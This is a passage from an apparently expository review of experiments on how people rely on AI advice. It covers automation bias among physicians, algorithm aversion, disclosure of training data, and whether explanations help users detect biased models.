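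Feedback had a larger effect in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026). Participants answered difficult questions about science, logic and probability, then discussed five of them with a chatbot that argued for one of two answers. When participants saw the correct answer after each discussion, they went along with a consistently right chatbot 67% of the time and a consistently wrong one 21% of the time. Without feedback, they went along with the right chatbot 38% of the time and the wrong one 48% of the time, and the researchers found no evidence that people relied more on the chatbot with the better record.

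Reliance generally started high and fell only when participants saw evidence of errors. This is a problem when the outcome of a decision stays hidden, as when a judge detains someone. Five conversations are a short record of use, but a longer one may not be more informative if the user never sees the right answer.

### Physicians trained to use AI

Students and online volunteers solving puzzles may have little knowledge with which to check the advice. Qazi and colleagues tested 44 doctors in a trial in Pakistan, reported in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. All the doctors had completed 20 hours of training that covered what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically.

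Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult diagnostic suggestions from ChatGPT-4o alongside their usual reference sources. For 22 physicians, the researchers inserted errors into the suggestions for three of the cases. The other 22 received suggestions without these errors. Three physicians scored the reasoning without knowing which group each answer came from. According to the trial's registration, *Trust or Verify?* (2025), participants earned points for plausible diagnoses, for the findings that counted for and against each one, and for sensible next steps.

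Physicians who received error-free suggestions scored 84.9% on average, and those who received some flawed ones scored 73.3%. After adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points. The adjusted difference in the accuracy of their leading diagnosis was larger, at 18.3 points. Only three of the six cases contained inserted errors, so if the two groups did equally well on the other three, the loss on the altered cases was about 28 points.

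Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu replied that wrong information from any source harms diagnosis. If so, a mistaken note from a colleague would also do harm, and the trial doesn't show any special deference to machines. The trial can't rule this out, because both groups got their suggestions from ChatGPT. It also had no group working without suggestions, so we don't know whether doctors given flawed suggestions did worse than they would have alone.

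A trial could settle the dispute by giving doctors the same erroneous suggestion and randomly telling them that it came from either an AI model or a fellow physician. If they accepted it more often under the AI label, that would be automation bias in the strict sense. If they accepted it equally often, Zwaan and colleagues would be right about the cause. A third group that received no suggestion would show how much harm the advice did. The answer matters for prevention, because warnings about AI would not address the problem if doctors were just as credulous towards colleagues.

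Jones and colleagues did compare AI advisers with human ones. Participants went along with the chatbot 83% of the time and with another person 65% of the time. This counts somewhat against Zwaan and colleagues, but the human advisers were other participants arguing in their own words, so the advice differed too. In another of the experiments, conversations with the chatbot persuaded people much more than a bare statement that the AI assistant considered a certain answer correct, which suggests that the quality of the argument matters.

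The trial also doesn't show whether the 20 hours of training helped, because every participant had received it. It does show that physicians with general knowledge of AI can still follow its errors. A later trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, also recruited AI-trained physicians, to test a way of prompting them to be more careful.

Knowing about language models in general is also different from knowing how a particular model was built. None of these experiments varied what people knew about a model's training data, labels or error rates on different kinds of cases. Holbrook and colleagues note that their participants had no insight into how the robot's software worked, but there was no comparison group that did. The experiments are good evidence that people often fail to tell good advice from bad, but not that the same people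 would have acted differently had they known how the model was built. Even a physician who knew exactly which records a model was trained on might be unable to spot its mistake about a particular patient.

### When people reject good advice

Experiments with planted errors are designed to detect when people follow AI advice too readily, and they reveal little about how often people reject advice that would have helped. In 2015 Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey described this opposite failure, which they named algorithm aversion. In their experiments, people chose between a statistical model's forecasts and a human's, for example of how well business students would perform. People who had seen the model make forecasts, including mistaken ones, were less likely to choose it, even if they had also seen it outperform the human.

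Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore found the reverse in 2019. In their experiments on numerical estimates and forecasts, ordinary people gave more weight to advice they believed came from an algorithm than to advice they believed came from a person, an effect the researchers called algorithm appreciation. The experiments varied the supposed source of the advice, similar to the comparison that the physician trial lacked, but they didn't test whether people could spot planted errors. Professionals who made forecasts for a living relied on the algorithm less than lay people did, which made their forecasts less accurate, so results from lay people may be a poor guide to how doctors would react.

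These findings conflict less than their names suggest. Dietvorst and colleagues showed people a model's mistakes before asking them to choose. Logg and colleagues mostly didn't show people how earlier advice had turned out, and neither did Holbrook and colleagues in the drone task. People seem to trust an unfamiliar model until they see it make mistakes. Jones and colleagues' results on feedback fit this pattern. Withdrawing trust is sensible if the model is unreliable, but harmful if it still makes fewer mistakes than the person.

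Expertise may also make people less willing to follow an algorithm. Medical Economics, a trade magazine, reports that roughly 75% of studies on the topic find algorithm aversion and that it is strongest among highly trained experts, including physicians. A count of studies doesn't show how large the effect is or how often it occurs at work. Still, it is a reason not to assume that doctors mainly err by deferring to AI. The physicians in the Pakistani trial could have trusted the flawed suggestions too much and also dismissed good ones too readily, and the published comparison would mainly reveal the first error.

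*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* measured both failures in the same people. In its experiment, 240 people with experience buying or evaluating used cars judged whether the asking prices in 16 online listings were reasonable or too high. Each listing came with a verdict from GPT-5.1. The researchers chose the listings so that 75% of the verdicts were right, using three car experts' opinions as the standard.

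Participants rejected the advice in 30.5% of all trials (correct advice in 20.8% and wrong advice in 9.7%), so rejecting it introduced an error more than twice as often as it corrected one. Their final decisions were right about 64% of the time, 11 percentage points lower than if they had always accepted the advice.

The ratio makes participants look less discerning than they were, since three quarters of the advice was right. If they had rejected advice at random, they would have introduced three errors for each one they corrected. They rejected 28% of right advice and 39% of wrong advice, so they had some ability to tell the two apart. To beat the model's 75% accuracy, they would have had to reject wrong advice at more than three times the rate of right advice, but they rejected it at only 1.4 times that rate.

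The same people accepted most of the model's wrong verdicts, which looks like automation bias, and rejected more than a quarter of its right ones, which looks like algorithm aversion. Trusting this model more overall would have improved their accuracy, because it was right three times as often as it was wrong. The experiment had no group judging prices without AI, so it can't show whether the advice improved people's judgments.

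The experiment also tested whether people take agreement between two assessments as a sign of good advice. GPT-5.1 judged each car separately from its photographs and from its specifications, and half of the participants saw these two assessments as well as the overall verdict. The researchers had made sure that the verdict was right equally often whether or not the assessments agreed, but participants still treated agreement as confirmation. When the assessments agreed, participants who saw them accepted more of the right verdicts (80.0%, compared with 70.8% for those who didn't) but rejected fewer of the wrong ones (25.0%, compared with 37.5%). When the assessments disagreed, seeing them made almost no difference. Both assessments came from the same model, so they could easily share a mistake.

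## Experiments that tell users how the model was built

If people accept an AI model's output because they don't know how developers built it, telling them should change how readily they accept it. Ideally, it would also help them reject wrong outputs and keep right ones. Several experiments have given people true or invented information about a model's developer, training data, labels or weaknesses, usually before showing them its output.

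### The same output from two supposed developers

In *User Judgment of an AI Model is Biased by its Description*, Chu, Karcz and colleagues (2025) tested a supposed AI trainer for job interviews that used no AI. Forty-two students from computer science courses each answered 13 questions in a practice interview by video call. Three trained coders rated by hand how concise and how anxious the answers sounded, on scales from 0 to 100, using the same procedure for every student. Some days after the interview, the students opened a web application that showed them these ratings and gave tips for improvement.

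Only the description of the model differed. Half the students read that a graduate student had built it with a decision tree, a simple model that sorts cases through a series of tests, and had trained it on 150 interview transcripts from their university. The other half read that Meta AI had built it with RoBERTa, a neural network for language, and had trained it on 63 million news articles and then on over 100 interview transcripts. Each description also labeled the model's complexity "Basic" or "Advanced". Students had to pass a quiz on the description to continue.

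Participants then rated 12 of their own answers while they could see the AI's ratings. They had already rated six of these answers before reading the description, so the researchers could measure how far their ratings moved towards the AI's.

The table's second column gives the chance, estimated from the paper's test statistics, that a random student from the advanced group scored higher than a random student from the basic group. This chance would be 50% if the description made no difference. The effect size *r* is the test statistic *z* divided by the square root of 42, the number of students.

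| Measure | Chance that the "advanced" student scored higher | *r* | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Movement towards the AI's ratings | 76% | 0.44 | 0.004 |
| Closeness to the AI's ratings | 74% | 0.42 | 0.007 |
| Agreement with the AI's tips | 69% | 0.33 | 0.031 |
| Willingness to apply the tips | 68% | 0.31 | 0.044 |
| Willingness to use the system in future | 66% | 0.28 | 0.061 |
| Trust questionnaire | 60% | 0.17 | 0.269 |

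The first two results are the strongest because they would remain significant after a strict correction for testing six measures. Chu and colleagues suggest that the description affected reliance (applying the tips) but not trust or the wish to use the system again. The table gives little support for this distinction. The effects on all six measures are in the same direction, and willingness to apply the tips differs from willingness to use the system by only two percentage points. A study of 42 students could easily miss a weak effect on trust.

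The students had some reason to expect more from the advanced model, since a network trained on a lot of text usually handles language better than a decision tree trained on 150 transcripts. But the advanced description mentioned no more interview transcripts than the basic one, and those were the data most like the students' own answers. The students also had better evidence than either description, because they could compare the AI's ratings with transcripts of their answers, in which the system highlighted the words behind each score. The description still affected how much they agreed with the AI's ratings.

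This looks like an effect of prestige, but the developer, the algorithm, the data and the summary label all changed together, so the study can't show which of them produced it. The word "Advanced" might have been enough by itself. Chu and colleagues warn that developers have an incentive to overstate their credentials, and that large companies may win acceptance more easily than small ones, regardless of the quality of their models.

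The experiment had no group that read nothing about the model, so it can't show whether crediting the model to Meta raised students' acceptance or crediting it to a graduate student lowered it. It also doesn't show overreliance, because the ratings were reasonably good and the students who discounted them may have been mistaken.

### Skewed training data

Facts about training data should be more useful than a developer's name, because they can reveal where a model is likely to fail. In *Racial Bias in AI Training Data*, Chen, Jang and Sundar (2025) tested whether people without technical training can use such facts to spot likely failures. In three online experiments, a total of 769 participants looked at sample training images for a system that was supposed to read emotions from faces.

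Penn State's *Most users cannot identify AI bias, even in training data*, a university account of the research, describes experiments that showed participants samples of training data. In the first, the happy faces were mostly white and the sad faces mostly Black. The second used samples that left out racial groups, for example by showing only white people in both categories. For the third, the researchers recruited equal numbers of Black and white participants and randomly assigned them to one of five samples: happy white and sad Black faces, the reverse, all white faces, all Black faces, or a sample in which race and emotion were unrelated. When asked whether the system treated every racial group equally, most participants reported no bias.

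Viewers will expect trouble only if they notice a pattern across these images and know something about how models learn. Training makes a model rely more on any feature that predicts the labels. If every happy face is white and every unhappy face is Black, skin colour predicts the labels as well as the shape of the mouth does, and no image in the sample separates the two. A model trained on such data may then classify a smiling Black person as unhappy. A viewer who checks the images one by one will find nothing wrong, because every label is correct.

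Viewers need to make a different inference to recognize bias when a group is missing from the training data. A sample of white faces, half happy and half unhappy, contains no false link between race and emotion. The viewer has to notice that other races are absent and know that models often do worse on kinds of faces they weren't trained on.

Answers to the question about equal treatment don't show whether a participant overlooked the pattern or saw it without realising that it would affect the model's output. Sundar, who was surprised by the result, said that people often "trust AI to be neutral, even when it isn't."

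### Whether a skewed sample should look like bias

Participants may have been right to report no bias, because a handful of images can be lopsided by chance. Suppose a large collection is half white and half Black in both categories, and someone draws four happy and four unhappy faces from it at random. There is about a 10% chance that at least three of the happy faces will be white and at least three of the unhappy faces will be Black, so a partial skew in such a small sample is weak evidence about the whole collection. A complete split, with four happy white faces and four unhappy Black ones, would occur by chance only once in 256 draws. Participants who saw samples that extreme had good reason to report bias, unless they assumed that somebody had picked the images merely as illustrations.

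Samples of only white faces are harder to judge. If three quarters of the faces in a collection are white, eight chosen at random will all be white about 10% of the time. Someone who lives in a mostly white country may also see nothing unusual in such a sample.

Skewed data makes biased output more likely but not certain. A developer can give extra weight to scarce examples, or test the finished model on each group and fix any problems. Someone who has seen only the data can't know whether the developer did so. The sensible answer may be that the system's fairness is unknown, which is different from believing that it treats everyone equally.

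This defence justifies the participants' reasoning more than it supports disclosure. Showing users the training data is supposed to alert them before the model makes mistakes. If most users see no cause for concern, it fails as a warning, even if their reasoning is sound.

### The exception among Black participants

Black participants perceived more bias than white participants when all the unhappy faces were Black. Penn State reports that this was often the only kind of sample in which they did so. Their suspicion was fairly specific, so general distrust of AI would not explain it well.

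Black participants may have recognised a familiar stereotype in a display that linked their group with negative emotion. They may also have had more reason to ask how a system trained on those images would treat people like them. Either would help explain why they connected the pattern in the data to people the system might misjudge when other viewers didn't. Both explanations fit the result, but the experiments tested whether people noticed bias and don't show why one group noticed it more.

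Penn State's account generalises the finding to users in "the negatively portrayed group", but the reported evidence concerns Black participants. If belonging to that group were enough to make users suspicious, white participants should have become just as suspicious when the unhappy faces were white.

The exception means that the people most likely to spot a problem in the data may be those the model is used to evaluate, while someone else decides whether to follow its output. A hiring manager or judge from another group could look at the same images and approve the system.

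### Mistakes that people do notice

People are much better at noticing wrong labels. Chen and Sundar (2023), in *Is this AI trained on Credible Data?*, showed 430 people sample training data for a similar system called Emotion Reader AI. In one version, all the labels were correct. In the other, half of the happy faces were labeled "sad" and half of the sad faces were labeled "happy". On a seven-point scale, participants rated the accuracy of the labels at 6.10 on average in the first version and 1.77 in the second, a difference of 3.64 standard deviations. People can see that "sad" is the wrong label for a smiling face without knowing anything about machine learning.

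This was an easy test, because when half of the labels are wrong in a task with two possible labels, they carry no more information than coin flips. Flaws in real training data are rarely so obvious, and offences missing from police records would not show up at all.

In the same experiment, participants quickly noticed biased performance. After seeing the training data, some watched the system classify two white and two Black faces. In the biased version, it got both white faces right and both Black faces wrong. People who saw this rated the system's racial bias at 4.07 out of 7 on average, only about the midpoint of the scale, compared with 1.70 among people who saw it get all four right. The first group became suspicious on fairly thin evidence, since a system that was right half the time for both groups would produce the same pattern by chance one time in 16.

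In the 2025 experiments, most people who perceived bias also did so after seeing the system make racially biased mistakes. Chen, the lead author, said that people who see such results "ignore the training data characteristics" and judge by the outcome. The outcome is easier to judge because it shows the error and who suffered it, whereas people looking at the training data have to predict the error. Mistakes about faces are unusually easy to spot, since nearly anyone can tell that a smiling person isn't sad. Few users could check a risk score or a tumour diagnosis at a glance, and by the time they learn of a mistake, it may have harmed someone.

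Seeing biased results weakened the link between credible training data and trust, but didn't remove it. Chen and Sundar measured three kinds of trust: belief that the system was competent, emotional attachment to it, and willingness to act on its output. Correct labels made the training data seem more credible, and this credibility was associated with higher trust of all three kinds. Among people who saw biased results, it was no longer associated with greater belief in the system's competence, but it was still associated with greater willingness to act on the output. The estimated increase in willingness was 1.4 to 1.8 points on the seven-point scale, depending on who had supposedly labelled the data, compared with 2.3 to 3.0 points among people who saw no results.

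According to the paper's summary, credible data raises trust "but not when the system shows bias", which is true only of belief in the system's competence. Willingness to act matters more for overreliance. Chen and Sundar suggest that participants may have treated two mistakes as a one-off. Participants also only answered a questionnaire and never had to follow or reject an actual classification. People who labelled three faces themselves showed no clear difference in their responses from people who watched someone else do it.

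### Claims that the data is diverse

A developer can tell people that the data is diverse instead of showing them images. Chen and Sundar (2024), in *Communicating and combating algorithmic bias*, tested such statements with 597 people. They independently varied whether the interface displayed racial diversity in the training data, whether it displayed racial diversity among the people who labelled the data, whether the system's results were racially biased, and whether it invited feedback from users.

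Either display of diversity triggered the representativeness heuristic, a habit of judging something by how closely it resembles a typical example. People expect a fair system to have diverse data. Those who used the heuristic tended to expect the system to be fairer and to trust it more. According to an earlier summary on Chen's website, people also expected the system to be more accurate.

It is reasonable to expect diverse data to make a model fairer, because missing groups are a real source of error. But diverse data rules out only some kinds of bias, and it doesn't correct labels that record arrests instead of crimes, for example. Diverse labellers offer even less assurance, since they may all be labelling the wrong thing. People who are told something true about one step in building a model may wrongly feel reassured about all the others.

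Chen and Sundar also wanted to know whether such statements could lead people to overlook biased results. Their 2023 paper cites Chen's doctoral research, which found that people who expected a system to be fair could trust it more even after seeing it produce biased results. Inviting feedback gave users a greater sense of agency, which was associated with more willingness to act on the output, but it made an unbiased system less usable for white participants.

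Together with the experiments on skewed images, this suggests that disclosure mainly helps the developer, because showing that the data is diverse raises trust, while showing data that lacks diversity does little to lower it among most viewers. No single experiment compared the two directly, and part of the difference may come from the format, since a statement is easier to take in than a set of faces. A written statement that every unhappy face in the data was Black might have worried more people than the faces did.

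Earlier research by Ariful Islam Anik and Andrea Bunt gives some support for describing training data in words. *Does Transparency About Training Data Change How Users Trust AI?* explains that they wrote descriptions of training data for everyday users and tested them in two studies with 44 participants. Chen and Sundar cite this research as evidence that information about the demographics of training data can help users identify bias. But they report that users in their own 2021 study could not tell racially balanced images from imbalanced ones. If a sentence states the proportions, readers don't have to find the pattern themselves, but they still have to work out what it means for the model's errors.

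### Telling people that a model is fragile

Developers can also tell users directly where a model fails. Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, tried this with a system for detecting melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, in photographs of skin. They preregistered the study, recording their hypotheses and methods in advance. One hypothesis was that trust would match the system's performance best among people who learned about its limitations.

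In the study, 418 people in the UK each saw 15 cases from a real model. Each case came with a score for how likely melanoma was, a score for how closely the photograph resembled the model's training data, and a map of the areas that most influenced the prediction. Participants rated their trust in each prediction and estimated its accuracy. The 10% of participants with the best accuracy estimates could earn a bonus.

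All participants first learned how to read the display. The researchers then randomly assigned them to one of five introductions. The fullest one explained that slightly rotating, blurring or brightening a photograph of skin could greatly change the prediction. The table gives average trust ratings, not adjusted for differences between the groups.

| Introduction | Average trust in the predictions (0 to 100) |
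|---|---|
| No examples | 66.8 |
| Two examples of confident predictions | 69.8 |
| Two examples of unconfident predictions | 71.3 |
| One example of each | 71.2 |
| One example of each, plus the warning about small changes | 73.1 |

People who received the warning trusted the predictions about six points more than people who saw no examples, and estimated the accuracy about six points higher. They had understood the warning, since they scored higher than the others on questions that tested this. Yet learning that a slight blur can change a cancer prediction would normally be a reason to trust the predictions less.

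The last two rows differ only in the warning, and the gap of about two points between them could easily be due to chance. The groups in the first and last rows also differed in whether they saw examples, so comparing them doesn't isolate the warning's effect. More information of any kind may have raised trust a little, and neither the warning about a serious weakness nor the examples of unconfident predictions seems to have lowered it.

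Participants learned from the warning that the model could be unstable, but not which of the 15 predictions would have changed if the photographs had been slightly different. They could therefore become more suspicious of all the predictions or of none. To trust the predictions selectively, they would have needed to see that a particular prediction changed when someone rotated its photograph.

Slightly higher trust was not necessarily overtrust, because average trust in all five groups was statistically indistinguishable from the accuracy of the predictions that people saw. Ventura and colleagues suspect that this match was a coincidence. Participants also only gave ratings and did not decide whether to accept or reject a diagnosis. They hardly distinguished trust from accuracy, and their ratings of the two correlated at 0.87.

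Ventura and colleagues conclude that the cases people saw mattered more than what the introduction told them. They divided the cases into five sets and measured how far each person's trust was from the model's performance on their set. The set people saw accounted for about 31% of the variation in this distance, and the introductions for a further 3%. Part of this difference comes from the measure itself, because the model performed better on some sets than on others, so the distance would vary between sets even if everyone gave the same rating. In the trust ratings, the sets accounted for 6.4% of the variation and the introductions for a further 5.4%, so the two mattered about equally.

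People didn't learn to match their trust to the model's performance, at least over 15 cases. They never found out which lesions were really melanomas, so they couldn't know which predictions had been wrong.

### Whether ignorance explains acceptance

None of these experiments measured how often informed and uninformed users followed right and wrong advice, so they cannot show that ignorance causes overreliance. The skin-lesion study came closest, since people with and without the warning saw a mixture of right and wrong predictions, but it recorded only their ratings. The experiments do suggest that not all information about a model makes its users more careful. Students agreed more with a model they believed came from Meta, and statements about diversity raised expectations of fairness. In both cases, information about the model's origins gave people a reason to accept its output but did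 not help them find its mistakes.

Information about training data can help people who can infer a model's likely errors from it. Most participants in the experiments on skewed images didn't make that inference, whether because they missed the pattern or because they didn't know what a model would learn from it. A developer could make the inference for them by stating that the training data contained few Black faces and that the model misreads Black faces more often as a result. To say this, the developer would need test results for each group as well as the training data. Such a statement also overlaps with warnings about error rates, a remedy that researchers have tested separately.

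General education about AI might also help people draw the inference themselves, and Chen and Sundar's team plans to work on AI literacy. But in the Pakistani trial, wrong suggestions lowered the scores of physicians who had already trained in using AI. A user who knows that a model makes more errors on one group knows which cases to check, but still needs a way to check them, such as a second photograph or a fresh look at the patient.

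## Experiments that explain the model's output

An explanation is information that developers display with an output to show why the model produced it. Users who can't tell from the training data where a model will fail might judge its outputs better if they see the reason for each one. For example, a judge who sees that a high risk score comes mostly from the defendant's neighbourhood can set the score aside. This works only if the explanation includes the factor that decided the output, and the judge recognises that factor as a bad reason and sets the score aside because of it. Experiments have found that people can go wrong at each of these steps.

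*Healthy skepticism in AI* (2026), an article on charts that explain AI models, notes that research in this area traditionally had the explicit mission "to enhance trust in AI models". It argues for supporting healthy scepticism as well. The two aims conflict when the model is bad, because an explanation that raises trust in it does harm.

### A model that fails every Black man

Correll, Havens and Nourani (2026), in *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models*, built an untrustworthy model to predict whether a candidate will pass the bar exam, which US lawyers need to pass to practise. Its only rule is that Black men fail and everyone else passes. The data cover about 20,000 people who took the exam between 1991 and 1997. Nearly all of them passed, so the model is right 93.7% of the time, but predicting that everyone passes would be right 94.8%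 of the time.

Compared with passing everyone, the rule gets one more answer right for each Black man who failed and one fewer for each who passed. It is 1.1 percentage points less accurate overall, so more Black men passed than failed, by about 220 if the figures cover all 20,000 candidates. The discrimination therefore makes the model less accurate, but someone who sees only the 93.7% figure cannot tell.

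The experiment had 83 participants from an online panel. Each reviewed eight candidates, saw the model's prediction for each candidate, and judged whether the candidate would pass. Correll and colleagues randomly assigned the participants to one of three displays, each adding correct information to the one before.

| Display | Contents | Participants | Average trust score | Perceived racial fairness (1 to 7) |
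|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | The university where computer scientists developed the model, the candidate's profile and the prediction | 28 | 16.8 | 3.9 |
| Model | The same, plus statistics on the model's accuracy | 27 | 20.1 | 4.8 |
| Everything | The same, plus charts of the candidate's scores and short profiles of three similar candidates | 28 | 25.3 | 4.8 |

People with the fullest display agreed with the model on 82.6% of candidates, compared with 69.5% for the other two groups. They were also more satisfied with the explanation, and they trusted the model more than the baseline group did. The middle group's trust did not clearly differ from either of the other groups'.

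Correll and colleagues report that over-reliance made up 89.3% of errors with the fullest display and 75.3% with the other two. If these are the participants' own errors, as the wording suggests, the increase is hard to interpret. People who agree with the model more often will reject fewer right predictions, so following wrong ones will make up a larger share of their mistakes even if it happens no more often. The overall figures are clearer. Across all three groups, participants agreed with the model on 73.9% of candidates but were right about only 66.6%. With two possible answers, this means they followed wrong predictions more often than they rejected wrong ones.

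Nobody fully identified the rule, though three people came close, for example by naming race together with family income. In the baseline group, 12 of 28 people mentioned a problem with race or gender. Fewer did in the groups that had more information. One participant wrote, "It's fair in that it has no racial or gender bias."

The evidence on perceived fairness is weaker than the evidence on agreement. Participants answered four questions about fairness, covering race, gender bias, bias in general and ethics. The displays made a statistically significant difference only to the answers about race (p = 0.035). A strict correction for asking four questions would require a p-value below 0.0125, so even this result might be due to chance. With fewer than 30 people in each group, though, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect.

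Correll and colleagues call the added material "trust junk", a term from Wall and colleagues, who used it for charts that raise trust without any meaningful connection to the model. The material in this experiment was accurate but omitted important information. The profiles of similar candidates gave their real exam results, not the model's predictions, which would have shown every Black man among them failing. The charts of grades and other scores also made it look as if the model used this data, when it used only race and gender.

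None of the three displays showed which factors determined the prediction. The experiment is therefore good evidence that irrelevant detail can make people agree with a model more, but it didn't test explanations that show the real reason for a prediction.

### The illusion of explanatory depth

Irrelevant detail may satisfy people because they are poor judges of their own understanding. In 2002 the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil named this the illusion of explanatory depth. *Understanding, fast and shallow*, a later study of the illusion, describes their method. Participants first rated how well they understood the workings of 48 items, such as zippers and can openers. They then wrote step-by-step explanations of four of the items, answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, read an expert's explanation and rated their understanding again.

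People rated their own understanding lower once they had tried to explain the mechanisms. They overestimated their understanding of causal mechanisms more than their knowledge of facts, film plots or procedures such as cooking pasta. People notice immediately when they can't name a capital city, but they may never have to test a vague idea of how a zipper works.

*I Think I Get Your Point, AI!* (Chromik, Eiband and colleagues, 2021) summarises four causes that Rozenblit and Keil proposed for why people overestimate their understanding of how things work. People overestimate how well they remember what they have seen. They assume they know how a system works because they can name its parts. They don't know what a complete explanation would look like, and they rarely practise giving one. People seem especially likely to confuse naming parts with understanding them when the system is an AI,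 since many AI explanations are lists of factors.

Chromik and colleagues showed people a model that predicted whether borrowers would fail to repay a loan. Its explanations used Shapley values, which measure how much each fact about an applicant raises or lowers the predicted risk. For example, having three or more dependants lowered one applicant's predicted risk by 7 percentage points. Adding all of an applicant's Shapley values to the average risk, which was 32%, gives the model's prediction for that applicant.

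A factor's contribution seems easy to follow, but it describes only one case. Having three dependants, for example, may affect the decision differently for an applicant with a bad credit record. Some participants who thought aloud generalised from a few cases, concluding for instance that self-employed people in rural areas are high risk, and missed the influence of another factor, such as gender.

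Participants rated their understanding on a seven-point scale after each stage. A rating of 4 meant they thought they knew the relative importance of the factors. In one study, a moderator supervised 40 people by video call, and in the other, 107 people worked online without supervision.

| Stage just completed | Supervised | Online |
|---|---|---|
| Seeing predictions without explanations | not included | 4.33 |
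| Exploring the explanations | 4.60 | 4.75 |
| Writing out how the model works | 3.95 | 4.61 |
| Predicting the model's output in a test | 4.10 | 4.63 |
| Seeing their test results | 3.73 | 3.64 |

In the online study, people rated their understanding higher after seeing the explanations, but after seeing their test results they rated it lower than they had at the start. They had answered an average of 2.66 of the eight questions correctly, compared with about 1.9 expected from guessing. The supervised group averaged 2.85. Writing an explanation lowered the supervised group's ratings but made little difference online, perhaps because the online participants spent less time on it.

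The test scores show that people understood little of the model, but not that the explanations were useless. Every group saw the explanations before taking the test, so scores might have been even lower without them. An inflated sense of understanding could also lead someone to accept a wrong prediction, but Chromik and colleagues didn't measure whether people relied on the model.

*Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences*, an essay on overconfidence among researchers, suggests that believing in a source's authority or mistaking a shallow explanation for a deep one could strengthen the illusion of understanding. Both might have affected people in the bar exam experiment, because its display named a prestigious university and contained many charts.

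### Charts that reveal a bias

Better explanations can make people trust a biased model less. Kaufman, Endres and colleagues (2025), in *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?*, surveyed 818 people, most of whom knew little or nothing about machine learning. Each person saw seven loan recommendations from a model, with a chart explaining each one. The model used five facts about the applicant, including sex. In a test set, the original model recommended loans for 24% of men and 1.4% of women.

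These charts did include the deciding factor. Most used bars, colours or numbers to show how far each fact had pushed the decision towards approval or refusal. One of the seven examples compared a man and a woman who were identical in every other respect but received different recommendations.

In the first part of the research, 438 people each saw charts in one of six widely used designs. Those who understood the model better tended to trust it less, but the link was fairly weak. The correlation was −0.28, so comprehension accounted for about 8% of the variation in trust.

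Perceived bias seems to explain why people who understood the charts better trusted the model less. Each additional point of comprehension was associated with 0.27 more points of perceived bias, and each point of perceived bias with 2.35 fewer points of trust. Multiplying these gives a drop of 0.63 points of trust for each point of comprehension. Kaufman and colleagues found no clear link between comprehension and trust once they accounted for perceived bias. People who understood the charts apparently lost trust because they saw something objectionable in them, so understanding a fair model would not give them this reason to lose trust.

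Correlations can't establish this order of events, so Kaufman and colleagues ran three experiments that changed one thing at a time. The figures below are differences measured in standard deviations.

| Change | Comprehension | Perceived bias | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stating the size and direction of each fact's effect | +0.68 | +0.22 | −0.26 |
| Replacing the biased model with a fairer one | −0.16 | −0.33 | +0.44 |
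| Adding charts that made the display more complex | −0.07 | −0.27 | +0.20 |

When the charts were clear, people's trust changed with how fair the model actually was. Some people still objected to the fairer model simply because its inputs included sex and age. All 19 non-binary participants in the research thought the model they saw was discriminatory.

The experiment with added charts had a similar result to the bar exam study. The model was just as biased and people understood its decisions almost as well, but they perceived less bias and trusted it more. The charts showed how the recommendation would change if one fact about the applicant changed. Even relevant information like this can apparently distract people from the most important fact. All these effects on trust are small to moderate, and they were measured with questionnaires, which don't show how many biased recommendations people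 would have followed.

People's own prospects had a much larger association with trust, which was higher when they thought the model would give them a loan. Kaufman and colleagues cite earlier research in which people trusted models that benefited them, even biased ones. But self-interest can't be the whole reason, because trust was also somewhat higher when people expected a refusal and thought it would be correct. People may trust a model more when they agree with its decision about them. Expecting either a loan or a correct refusal was associated with 1.26 standard deviations more trust and 0.98 less perceived bias.

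The direction of cause is uncertain here too, because people who already trust a model may expect it to treat them well. One of the trust questions was also specifically about a loan "for you", which would strengthen the link. Still, if people judge a model partly by how it would treat them, those it favours are the least likely to object. This resembles the finding that Black participants were more likely than white participants to see bias when all the unhappy faces in a training sample were Black.

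### Recognising a bias without correcting it

People who recognise a bias may still follow biased predictions. In *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Goyal, Baumler and colleagues (2023) asked people to predict whether loan applicants would repay on time. They used real profiles from the lending site Prosper and added either a gender or a university to each. They trained one model to be biased against women and another against applicants from women's colleges.

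Participants saw the model's prediction for each of ten applicants, and some also saw a chart showing how much each fact about the applicant had contributed. A chart that listed gender helped people notice that the model was unfair, but one that listed the university did not, even though the university was the source of the bias. To see the problem, participants would have to know which colleges admit only women and connect that with the model's predictions.

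In both versions, the charts made people more likely to accept the biased predictions. Seeing that gender had counted against an applicant did not lead people to discount it, which is a serious problem for the idea that explanations let users correct a model. Participants may have treated any stated reason as support for the prediction, or they may have thought gender predicted repayment. Their task was to predict who would repay, and the researchers had not yet mentioned fairness.

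Before the next ten applicants, the researchers told participants that the model was biased, and told some of them how closely each university was associated with gender. With the university model, people who learned both facts recognised the unfairness more often and predicted repayment for more of the disadvantaged applicants. People who learned only about the bias did too, if they had the charts. An explanation may therefore need to include what is wrong with the factor it identifies. Image explanations shown to clinicians raise a similar difficulty, since clinicians can't tell from a highlighted area what the model inferred from it.

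People don't always defer to a model after noticing bias. Goyal and colleagues cite research by Schoeffer and others in which explanations that highlighted protected characteristics, such as gender, made a model seem less fair, and people who thought it less fair overrode it more. But they couldn't tell which predictions the bias had affected, and they also overrode the model in cases where doing so made the decisions less fair.

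### Explanations compared with feedback

Learning whether predictions come true can affect trust more than learning the reasons for them. *Impact of Model Interpretability and Outcome Feedback on Trust in AI* (Ahn, Almaatouq and colleagues, 2021) compared these effects in two experiments with 1,511 people. Participants estimated the chance that couples who had met at a speed-dating event would want a second date. They then saw a model's estimate for each couple and could revise their own. The model was right about 79% of the time, and participants earned more money for more accurate estimates.

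Some participants received no explanation, some saw a bar chart of the factors that mattered most to the model overall, and some saw a chart of the factors behind each of its estimates. Half of each group also learned, after revising each estimate, whether the couple had matched. The researchers measured trust by weight of advice, which is how far people moved towards the model's estimate.

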